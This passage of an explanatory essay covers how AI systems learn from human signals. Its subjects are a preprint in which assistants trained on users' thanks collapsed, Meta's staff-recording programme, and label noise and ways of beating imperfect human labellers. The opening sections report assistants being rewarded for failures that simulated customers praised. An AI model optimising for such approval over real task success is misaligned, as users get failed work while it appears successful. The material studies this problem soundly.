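Four of the five runs with this version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite farewell. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the oracle. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, and suggests limiting an oracle run to two lessons a day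 to find out.

### Customers who cannot see the result

The simulated shopper always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service test in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. In one conversation, the customer asked the assistant to cancel all upcoming flights. The assistant failed to do so, but the customer couldn't tell and said that everything was perfect.

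The sense correctly classified such thanks as approval of the result. Even so, 80% of the conversations it selected as lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter assistants went from completing 23% of test tasks to completing 4%. Interpreting the customers' words better would not have helped, because the customers didn't have the information.

Training on true outcomes, with the oracle as judge, also lowered the same model's overall score here, from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson was correct. Nearly three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the assistants succeeded most often. Their airline scores rose from 28% to 35%, but their scores on telephone support, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The choice of judge made less difference to the smaller model, whose overall score fell from 21% to 15% with the sense and to 13% with the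 oracle.

Across 97 of the two-week WebShop runs, the share of lessons that were failures had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. This is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because an assistant that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is a fairer comparison, since all the assistants start with about the same ability. In seven of the 20 runs with the sense, the assistant learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven collapsed. None of the other 13 collapsed, though one never learned anything.

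The results depend heavily on the setting. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp chose how often the shopper said a polite farewell, which real people may do more or less often. The instructions for building the third version of the sense also included an example almost identical to the farewells that the second had misclassified, which makes the third version's improvement on them less impressive. The models were tiny by current standards, and most conditions had only three to five runs. Only the other judges allowed retries, which may explain part of their gap to the oracle.

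The skill was also simple, since the assistants mostly learned to press the "Buy Now" button. The quality of their purchases hardly changed. The study is a single-author preprint with funding from a company the author belongs to. It gives good reason to worry about using thanks as a training signal, but it doesn't estimate how often a large commercial assistant would fail in this way.

Kongsilp suggests that future systems learn from what users do, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, because politeness does not affect actions. Some employers have begun to record actions on a much larger scale.

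### Recordings of staff at work

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would record how they used their work computers. The software, called the Model Capability Initiative, logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots. According to Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'*, which relays reporting by Reuters and Business Insider, the software covered full-time employees and contingent workers. It ran on approved programs and websites, including Gmail and Google Chat.

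Meta wanted to build agents that could operate a computer, and thought existing models handled features such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts poorly. A screenshot and the click that follows it make a natural training example, with the screen as the situation and the click as the label. A whole task is a long sequence of these pairs. The programme was broader than a learning apprentice because it recorded ordinary work whether or not an assistant was helping with it.

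A screen recording can capture almost everything a person does on a computer without showing why she does it. It also captures information that isn't needed for training. Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that Meta's employees worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that the data would help Meta build systems to replace them. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content. According to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, it also said that managers had no access to the data and that the data would not be used in performance reviews.

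At first, Meta employees could not opt out. When one asked how to, the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no such option on a work laptop. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* notes that employees had agreed to the monitoring of work devices when they joined. General monitoring, however, differs from training a model on the results. Companies in the United States have broad freedom to monitor staff if they give notice. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* cites the legal scholar Valerio De Stefano, who thinks the practice would probably violate data protection law in Europe.

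Meta loosened the rules after workers protested. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition (the count later passed 1,800), and Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to an internal memo described by Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request for a permanent exemption.

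The programme stopped because a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, which included private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported the suspension on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Meta has since said that participation would be optional if the programme returned, and Mathur described it as still suspended in mid-September.

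Meta has not explained how it used the recordings, and what it gained from them is unclear. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, a manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth told staff the same month that it had been more useful than expected.

Press accounts of the programme mention no payment to staff beyond their normal wages. The question of payment also arises when employers sell existing records. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* describes six-figure offers to companies for their emails, internal messages and documents, and notes that the employees who wrote them may receive nothing. Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa calls it an "ethically gray area" whether employees' consent to data collection at work extends to a later sale. Employees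 may not know that a sale has taken place, whereas programmers with personal Copilot accounts can opt out of training.

Freelancers who produce training data are paid for it, but this doesn't settle the question of consent. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four EU countries about Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI on which more than 900,000 freelancers do this work. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. They also allege that four workers asked for copies of their data and got no answer. Scale AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

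Pay can also affect the quality of the data. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for the research collective DiPLab, said workers told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That leaves them about seven minutes per task even if they work the full 24 hours, and a model trained on their answers will learn from hurried decisions.

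## Why a system that copies people inherits their mistakes

Suppose the skin clinic avoids all of these recording problems. Its doctors work without an assistant and without hurry, and the software stores each photograph with the doctor's real decision. A model trained on these records can still miss melanomas, because it learns to predict what the doctors decide rather than what the lesions are.

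### What the model estimates

During training, the model looks at a photograph and gives a probability that the doctor flagged the lesion. A common measure of its error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the decision on record. Suppose many photographs look alike, the doctors flagged a share q of them, and the model gives all of them the probability p. The average loss is:

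loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero, which happens when p equals q. With enough examples and a flexible enough model, training on human labels therefore leads towards this quantity, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(doctor flags the lesion | recorded facts)

Training on outcome labels works the same way, except that q is now the share of melanomas. It leads towards a different quantity:

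P(lesion is a melanoma | recorded facts)

For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 small pink lesions that look alike in photographs, 40 are melanomas, but the doctors flagged only 10, of which 8 were melanomas. A model trained on the doctors' decisions will learn to predict 10% for each lesion, and one trained on the outcomes will learn to predict 40%. Scored against the decisions, a prediction of 10% has an average log loss of 0.33 and a prediction of 40% has a loss of 0.55, so training on the decisions would penalise a model for predicting the true rate of melanoma.

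For lesions with the same recorded facts, the gap between the two quantities depends on the doctors' two kinds of mistake:

P(flagged) − P(melanoma) = P(flagged but harmless) − P(cleared but melanoma)

For the pink lesions this is 2% − 32%, or −30 percentage points. The two quantities are equal if the doctors are always right about that kind of lesion, or if false alarms and missed melanomas are equally common. If the doctors had cleared five melanomas and flagged five harmless lesions, the estimate would be correct even though ten decisions were wrong. The decisions alone don't show whether either condition holds.

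Whose decisions are recorded also matters. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's version of the standard. If several people label each case and the developers keep only the majority answer, the model never learns that the labelers disagreed. A "soft" label keeps more information by recording 0.6 when six of ten doctors flag a lesion, but it still describes only the doctors' judgments, not whether they were right.

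### Why a test of agreement can favour the worse system

Developers often test a model by comparing its answers with human labels that they kept out of training. Three hypothetical systems read the clinic's 1,000 lesions. One reproduces every decision the doctors made, one is always right, and one clears every lesion without looking at it.

| System | Agreement with the doctors | Melanomas flagged | Harmless lesions cleared |
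|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 100% | 80 of 100 | 810 of 900 |
| Always right | 89% | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 |
| Clears everything | 83% | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 |

The perfect copy gets the top score even though it misses the same 20 melanomas as the doctors. The system that is always right loses a point for each of the 110 lesions the doctors got wrong, so it scores only six percentage points higher than a system that never finds a melanoma.

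Treating the doctors' labels as the truth would distort sensitivity even more. The doctors flagged 170 lesions, and the system that is always right would flag only 80 of those, so its apparent sensitivity would be 47%. A developer who saw that figure might well retrain the system until it made the same mistakes as the doctors.

Agreement was the right test for CAP, but in the clinic a disagreement shows only that either the doctor or the system is wrong. Someone needs an outcome label to find out which.

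A similar problem affects models that express doubt. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that when experts disagree, reducing their opinions to a single yes or no favours models that match that label over models that give realistic probabilities. If six of ten doctors flag a lesion, the label becomes "flag", and a model that answers 99% will score better than one that answers 60%.

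A doctor's decision can differ from the truth for three main reasons. Most doctors may make the same mistake, the doctor may know something the computer doesn't, or she may be answering a different question from the one the developers care about.

### Mistakes that most people make

The doctors share the error of missing pink melanomas, so more records from them would only make the model's 10% estimate more precise. Mistakes that vary from one doctor to another do less damage because they can partly cancel out in a large data set.

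Shared errors are hard to detect because they look like expert consensus. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) present a method that learns from experts' decisions where the experts seem consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. They warn that experts may be consistent because they share a false belief or a bias, and that this can't be ruled out from the data alone. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether to trust the consensus.

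Two older studies from Google show how such errors get into labels. Both concern diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to vision loss. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs to detect "referable" disease, meaning disease serious enough to need closer follow-up. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times.

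In one test, eight ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and their majority decision served as the correct answer. On 8,788 photographs of adequate quality, the network had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the photographs that the majority considered referable.

Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged that their network might do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. Their test could not have revealed this weakness, because it would have counted the ophthalmologists' misses as correct answers.

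In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used discussion to look for such misses. Three retina specialists first graded a new set of photographs independently, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process known as adjudication.

After adjudication, 210 of the 1,813 photographs of adequate quality showed moderate or worse retinopathy. Working alone, the specialists had each found between 74% and 82% of these cases. A majority vote of their first grades would have found 88%, since a vote can correct a mistake made by only one of the three specialists. But it preserves a mistake that two of them make, and it would have missed 25 cases. In 22 of those, the majority had seen no retinopathy at all.

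Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade in 193 cases. A retina specialist reviewed these cases and found that in 69 the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another 39 cases involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, and in 33 of these the majority grade was too high. A speck of dust can appear in the same place in many photographs from one camera, so a model could learn to treat it as a sign of disease.

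Adjudicated grades are still human labels. The specialists discussed only the photographs they initially disagreed on, so any mistake that all three made at first remained in the final grades.

### What better labels change

Label quality can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In one experiment, Gulshan and colleagues kept their trained network fixed and varied how many grades per photograph they used to determine the correct answers. When they used one grade instead of all the available ones (4.5 on average), the network's measured specificity at 97% sensitivity fell by 36% in relative terms. Using more grades per photograph for training brought no improvement.

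Krause and colleagues tested three networks against both the specialists' majority grades and the adjudicated ones. They measured the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. These are the results for moderate or worse retinopathy:

| Source of the correct answers | Original network | With sharper images | Final network |
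|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudication | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The majority grades made the two weaker networks look better than the adjudicated grades did, which made the final network's advantage seem smaller.

The choice of labels mattered more for detecting mild disease. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against adjudicated grades, but by less than one percentage point when measured against majority grades. In the original low-resolution images, a microaneurysm could fill one pixel or less. If most graders overlooked many microaneurysms, a network that detected them in sharper images would score little better against the majority grades. A developer with only those grades might have decided that sharper images were not worth the extra computing.

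These results are more about testing than training. Krause and colleagues trained the final network on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades. They used adjudicated grades for another 3,737 photographs to choose settings such as the image resolution. They credit this small set with much of the improvement, but the final network also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design. They didn't separate these effects, and they left training on adjudicated grades for future work.

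The final network found 97.1% of the moderate or worse cases, more than any of the specialists had found alone. This was partly because its developers set it to flag doubtful cases, which lowered its specificity to 92.3%, compared with about 99% for the specialists. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an algorithm's specificity was much closer to that of human graders. On 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, with adjudicated grades as the standard, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the human graders. A model trained on human labels therefore doesn't necessarily repeat every mistake that human graders make.

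A more recent experiment, *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026), directly measured how wrong labels affect training. It tested retinopathy classifiers on 1,400 photographs with correct labels. A classifier trained on data with 6% wrong labels reached an accuracy of 95.93%. After corrections reduced the share of wrong labels to 1.5%, accuracy rose to 96.50%, close to the 96.57% reached with no wrong labels. The 6% of wrong labels thus led to about nine extra mistakes in 1,400 photographs.

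That loss is small, but its size depends on where the wrong labels are. If they are scattered across all kinds of photographs, most examples of each kind still have the right label, and the model can learn from those. If the same number of wrong labels all fall on one kind of lesion, the model has few correct examples of it and may get nearly every new case wrong. The model's overall accuracy could still look good if that kind of lesion is rare.

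### Facts that never reach the computer

A copy can also make mistakes that no doctor made. Suppose another 100 lesions look alike in photographs. Seventy patients tell the doctor that their lesion hasn't changed for years, and she correctly clears them. The other 30 tell her that theirs has grown in the last month, and she correctly flags them.

The model receives only the photographs, so it estimates a 30% chance of a flag for all 100 lesions. If it suggests the more likely decision, it will clear every lesion, including the 30 melanomas. Biopsy results wouldn't help it tell the two groups apart, because the photographs would still look the same. The clinic would have to record what the patients said.

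Radiologists face a similar difficulty when they have only the image. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) collected two sets of labels for 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without any patient history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports written during the patients' care, without seeing the images. The radiologists who wrote those reports often knew why the patient needed the X-ray.

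The image labels and the report labels differed considerably for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. The consultants agreed almost perfectly on what the reports said, with a kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But kappa between the image labels and the report labels was only about 0.22. Of the 148 X-rays with consolidation according to the reports, 93 had no positive label from the image. The senior radiologist explained that doctors often use the patient's history to distinguish consolidation from other causes of a pale area on the X-ray.

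Fytas and colleagues then ranked existing models against each set of labels. The model that ranked first for consolidation on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, the model that ranked first on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. The rankings hardly changed for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, which is easier to recognise without the patient's history. Some of the changes in rank may reflect small differences between models with similar scores. Even so, a hospital's choice of model could depend on which labels it used for the test.

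Fytas and colleagues think the better set of labels depends on what is being tested. Image labels are suited to testing what a model can detect in an X-ray, and report labels to testing whether it reaches the same conclusion as a doctor who knows the patient. An assistant that trains on reports but receives only images has to predict conclusions that depend partly on information it lacks.

Missing information also makes experts disagree more with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This suggests that adding information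 to the questions would reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to individual cases.

### Decisions that answer another question

A doctor may flag a lesion for biopsy even if she thinks the chance of melanoma is only 5%, because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. If all her colleagues would do the same, a model trained on their decisions will give the lesion a 100% chance of being flagged. This correctly predicts what the doctors will do, but anyone who reads it as the chance of cancer will overestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

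Some of the clinic's 90 false alarms may therefore be sensible caution. A model that copies them also copies the doctors' preference about how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one melanoma, and another clinic may have a different preference.

Radiologists' written reports don't list everything visible in an X-ray. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) examined 2,160 sets of chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection that many developers use for training. Its labels come from software that extracts findings from the original reports. When radiologists reviewed the images again, they found an enlarged heart in 1,080 cases, but the labels recorded it in 14 of them.

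The main problem was the reports, not the software. Of the 1,066 cases without the label, 1,011 had reports that didn't mention an enlarged heart, and only 55 had reports that explicitly ruled one out. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues suggest that in acute care, radiologists may concentrate on the reason for the X-ray and leave out long-standing conditions. A doctor looking for pneumonia may see an enlarged heart that is already known about and not write it down. Her report can be adequate for the patient's care, but the heart will be labeled as normal in the training set.

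The positive labels were much more reliable, with 14 of the 16 correct. Labels for fluid around the lungs also agreed better with the radiologists' review than those for other conditions. The study doesn't show how much the missing labels harm training, because it had too few positive examples for a fair comparison between models trained on the two kinds of label. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports poor labels in such collections. Two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two collections, including MIMIC-CXR, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels.

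Outcome labels can also measure the wrong thing. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls a social worker should investigate. Models at such hotlines predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. But the staff want to know whether the child is at risk, and many children at risk need help other than removal. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that the staff treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals did not. In those cases, the staff's decisions contained information about risk that the outcome label left out.

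## How a copy can outperform the people it learned from

A model trained only on people's decisions, without outcome labels, can still make fewer mistakes than they do. Some human mistakes are *random errors*, which vary from person to person, or from one occasion to the next, on the same kind of case. The model can avoid many of these, but not the errors that most people share.

A model might beat the average member of a team, its best member, or the answer the members would reach by pooling their judgments. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's conjecture was about the best member. Most studies make only one or two of these comparisons.

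### The most common decision

Suppose a doctor reviews photographs of 100 melanomas that look alike. She knows the signs, but she is sometimes tired or distracted, so she flags 80 and clears 20. A model trained on her decisions will estimate an 80% chance that she flags such a lesion. If its developers have it suggest "flag" at random 80% of the time, it will miss about 20 of the next 100, just as she does. If they have it always suggest her most common decision, it will flag all 100.

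In language models, a setting called *temperature* controls this choice. The program raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 80% and 20%. At 0.5, they become 94% and 6%. Close to zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer.

The same rule makes some mistakes more common. The doctors cleared 90 of the 100 small pink lesions in the earlier example, so a model that follows the rule will clear all 100. It will miss all 40 melanomas among them, whereas the doctors missed 32. The rule helps only with the kinds of cases that people usually get right.

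### Models of judges

Psychologists tested this idea long before neural networks were widely used. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic the patient seemed.

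Goldberg then built a model of each psychologist, a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He chose the weights to reproduce that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. Unlike a person, the model always gives the same rating to the same scores.

He measured accuracy as the correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Psychologists | Models of them |
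|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Of the 29 models, 86% were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologist, so the advantage did not come only from fitting old cases.

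The typical model therefore beat the average psychologist by a small margin, but it did not beat the best psychologist or the pooled ratings of all 29. The most accurate model beat every psychologist, but it copied someone whose own ratings scored only 0.36. Without the diagnoses, nobody could have known which model to pick. Goldberg found that neither a psychologist's consistency nor their agreement with the group reliably identified the best one.

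He also gave a formula for when a model will beat its judge:

model's accuracy − judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings, and Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. C is the correlation between what each sum leaves unexplained, so it captures any valid use the judge makes of more complicated patterns.

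The first half of the formula is the gain from removing the judge's inconsistency, and the second half is the loss from ignoring those patterns. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The gain was therefore about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, so the model did slightly better than the psychologist. For a model of 29 people's average ratings, the gain was smaller because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The gain was about 0.04 and the loss about 0.05, so the model did slightly worse than the ratings it copied.

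### Did the models learn the judges' skill?

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, doubted that models built from a judge's decisions succeed by extracting the judge's expertise. He and a colleague had compared these models with weighted sums of scores, after putting the scores on a common scale. They tried equal weights, and also weights that were random except that each score counted in the right direction.

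| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

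The last row comes from a study that Dawes published in 1971. An admissions committee had rated applicants to a psychology department, and the faculty later rated the students it admitted. The models used an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The model's accuracy of 0.25 nominally beat the committee's combined judgment, since the members' average rating scored 0.19. But the committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year, and 23 is far too few to tell 0.25 from 0.19.

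Random weights did about as well as the models of judges, or better, in all four rows. Dawes's explanation is that almost any weights, including the judges', give results close to those of the best weights as long as each score counts in the right direction. In his view, people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the models did slightly worse than the people they copied. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right about 74% of the time on average, and models of them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios that the models used, and 72% of the models were then more accurate than the loan officers they copied.

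These studies are good evidence that a consistent copy can beat an inconsistent person, but weaker evidence about an assistant that reads photographs. Goldberg's models started with 11 scores that psychologists had designed to be informative, whereas the clinic's model has to learn which features of a photograph are useful from the doctors' decisions alone.

### Three doctors and one vote

Pooling can remove more error than copying one person, because it can correct a mistake that someone makes every time. Suppose three of the clinic's doctors read every lesion. Each has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent, so one doctor's mistake on a lesion makes a colleague's no more likely. The majority flags a melanoma if all three doctors flag it or exactly two do:

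0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The same calculation gives the specificity:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The vote therefore correctly classifies about 90 of the 100 melanomas and about 875 of the 900 harmless lesions. With five such doctors, sensitivity rises to 94.2% and specificity to 99.1%.

Now suppose that all three doctors miss the same 10 melanomas, while each still finds 80 in total. Each doctor then finds 80 of the other 90, or 88.9%. The majority finds 96.6% of those 90, which is 87 melanomas, so its sensitivity is about 87%. Adding more doctors who miss the same 10 brings the total closer to 90 but can't raise it further, because every doctor votes to clear those 10.

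In most clinics only one doctor assesses each lesion, so a majority vote isn't possible. A model can approximate one by learning from ten doctors' decisions about similar lesions and suggesting the most common decision.

A group's combined judgment is not always more accurate than its best member's. In Goldberg's study, the average of all 29 ratings was more accurate than the typical psychologist but less accurate than the best. When skill varies widely, the weaker members can outweigh the stronger ones.

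### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested pooling in chess. They first proved that a model cannot beat its best teacher on average if it reproduces the teachers' decisions in proportion and each teacher is equally likely to have made the recorded decision in any given case. The model's average score then equals the average of the teachers' scores. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most common decision, which removes this limit if that decision is good enough.

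Zhang and colleagues trained models on games from the chess site Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each learned to continue the written record of a game. They did not give the models the rules, the players' ratings or a reward for winning. They then rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings close to 1,500, higher than those of the best players they learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform its best players. The experiment did not include a vote among the human players, so it is unknown whether the models would have beaten the players' combined judgment.

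A weak player may play reasonably well and then make a serious mistake at a key moment. If different players make different mistakes, the good move can still be the most common one. Consistent with this, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. The variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose, but they could measure this only in positions with many recorded moves, mostly in openings and endgames, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also caution that removing errors does not show that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

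### Estimating reliability without the answers

Giving everyone an equal vote wastes information when some people are more reliable than others. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each person's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. In their example, five anaesthetists had assessed 45 patients before surgery.

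A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose doctors A, B and C make independent errors, and each is right equally often on melanomas and harmless lesions. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This rearranges to:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The three pairs of doctors give three such equations. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of lesions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two equations that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If A does better than guessing, 2a − 1 is 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

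Dawid and Skene's method also allows each person to make different kinds of error at different rates. For the clinic it would work like this:

1. For each lesion, take the share of doctors who flagged it as a first estimate of the probability of melanoma.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional answers, and use them to estimate each doctor's sensitivity and specificity and the overall share of melanomas.
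3. Recalculate the probability for each lesion, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For example, suppose the method estimates that 10% of lesions are melanomas. It gives A a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and gives B and C 60% and 70%. A flags a lesion that B and C both clear. Step 3 multiplies the initial odds of melanoma by a factor for each doctor's decision:

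odds = (0.10/0.90) × (0.95/0.02) × (0.40/0.70) × (0.40/0.70) ≈ 1.72

This is a probability of about 63%, so A's opinion outweighs the other two.

The method still depends on the doctors making independent errors. If all three overlook pink melanomas, the calculation treats their agreement as a sign of reliability. The method also needs several doctors to have read the same lesions, which a clinic's ordinary records may not provide. Where those conditions hold, it can improve on an equal vote, but its estimates can be poor if each doctor has read only a few lesions.

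### People who are good at different cases

A team can also be more skilled than its best member because its members know different things. Suppose one doctor correctly diagnoses 95% of facial lesions but only 60% of lesions on the feet, and a colleague's rates are the reverse. If half the lesions are of each type, each doctor is right 77.5% of the time.

Suppose the clinic sends 90% of facial lesions to the first doctor and 90% of foot lesions to the second. Then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%, of the recorded decisions are right. A model that reproduces these decisions in proportion to how often the doctors made them will beat both doctors, even without choosing the most common decision. Zhang and colleagues' limit does not apply here, because the doctors are no longer equally likely to have read each lesion. If the clinic had assigned patients at random, the model would be right only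 77.5% of the time. If it had sent 90% of each type of lesion to the doctor who was worse at reading it, the model would be right 63.5% of the time.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this as a condition for two experts. A model that copies them in proportion to their shares of the recorded decisions in each case can beat both only if the difference in their skill, multiplied by the difference in their shares, is positive on average across cases. In the example, this average is 0.35 × 0.8, or 0.28.

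They tested this and two related effects with simulated experts, who wrote sentences about fictional people and places. In the first test, on random errors, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong. A model trained on 100 experts still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities and the right one was the most common. But a choice between "flag" and "clear" has only one wrong answer, so doctors who were right 20% of the time would produce a model that was nearly always wrong.

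In the second test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about the ones they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

The third test asked questions that no single expert had all the facts to answer. For instance, one expert might know who founded a company, and another might know where the founder was born. A small language model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. When the model first wrote out the intermediate fact, such as the founder's name, it got more than 60% right.

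The trained models beat the best simulated expert in all three tests. Abreu and colleagues did not compare the models with the experts' pooled answers, and they acknowledge the controlled setting as a limitation. Real experts may be less likely than simulated ones to keep to what they know, and a clinic can't assume its patients reach the right doctor.

### Fifteen successful games

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) tested this with real people in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*. Their system learned to play a training game in which the player deploys decoys to protect a ship from missiles. A decoy that draws off one missile can steer another into the ship, so both timing and position matter.

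At each step, the system compared the action the player took with every action the player could have taken instead. One decision therefore produced many training pairs, which helps when there are few games to learn from. The system learned from these pairs to predict which of two actions a player would prefer. It then played the action that did best across all such comparisons.

Gombolay and colleagues used 16 scenarios in which at least one player had saved the ship from every missile. They trained the system on successful games from 15 scenarios, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each scenario. The system scored 87,540 on average, compared with 74,728 for the human players. It beat the average human score in 12 scenarios and fell short in 4.

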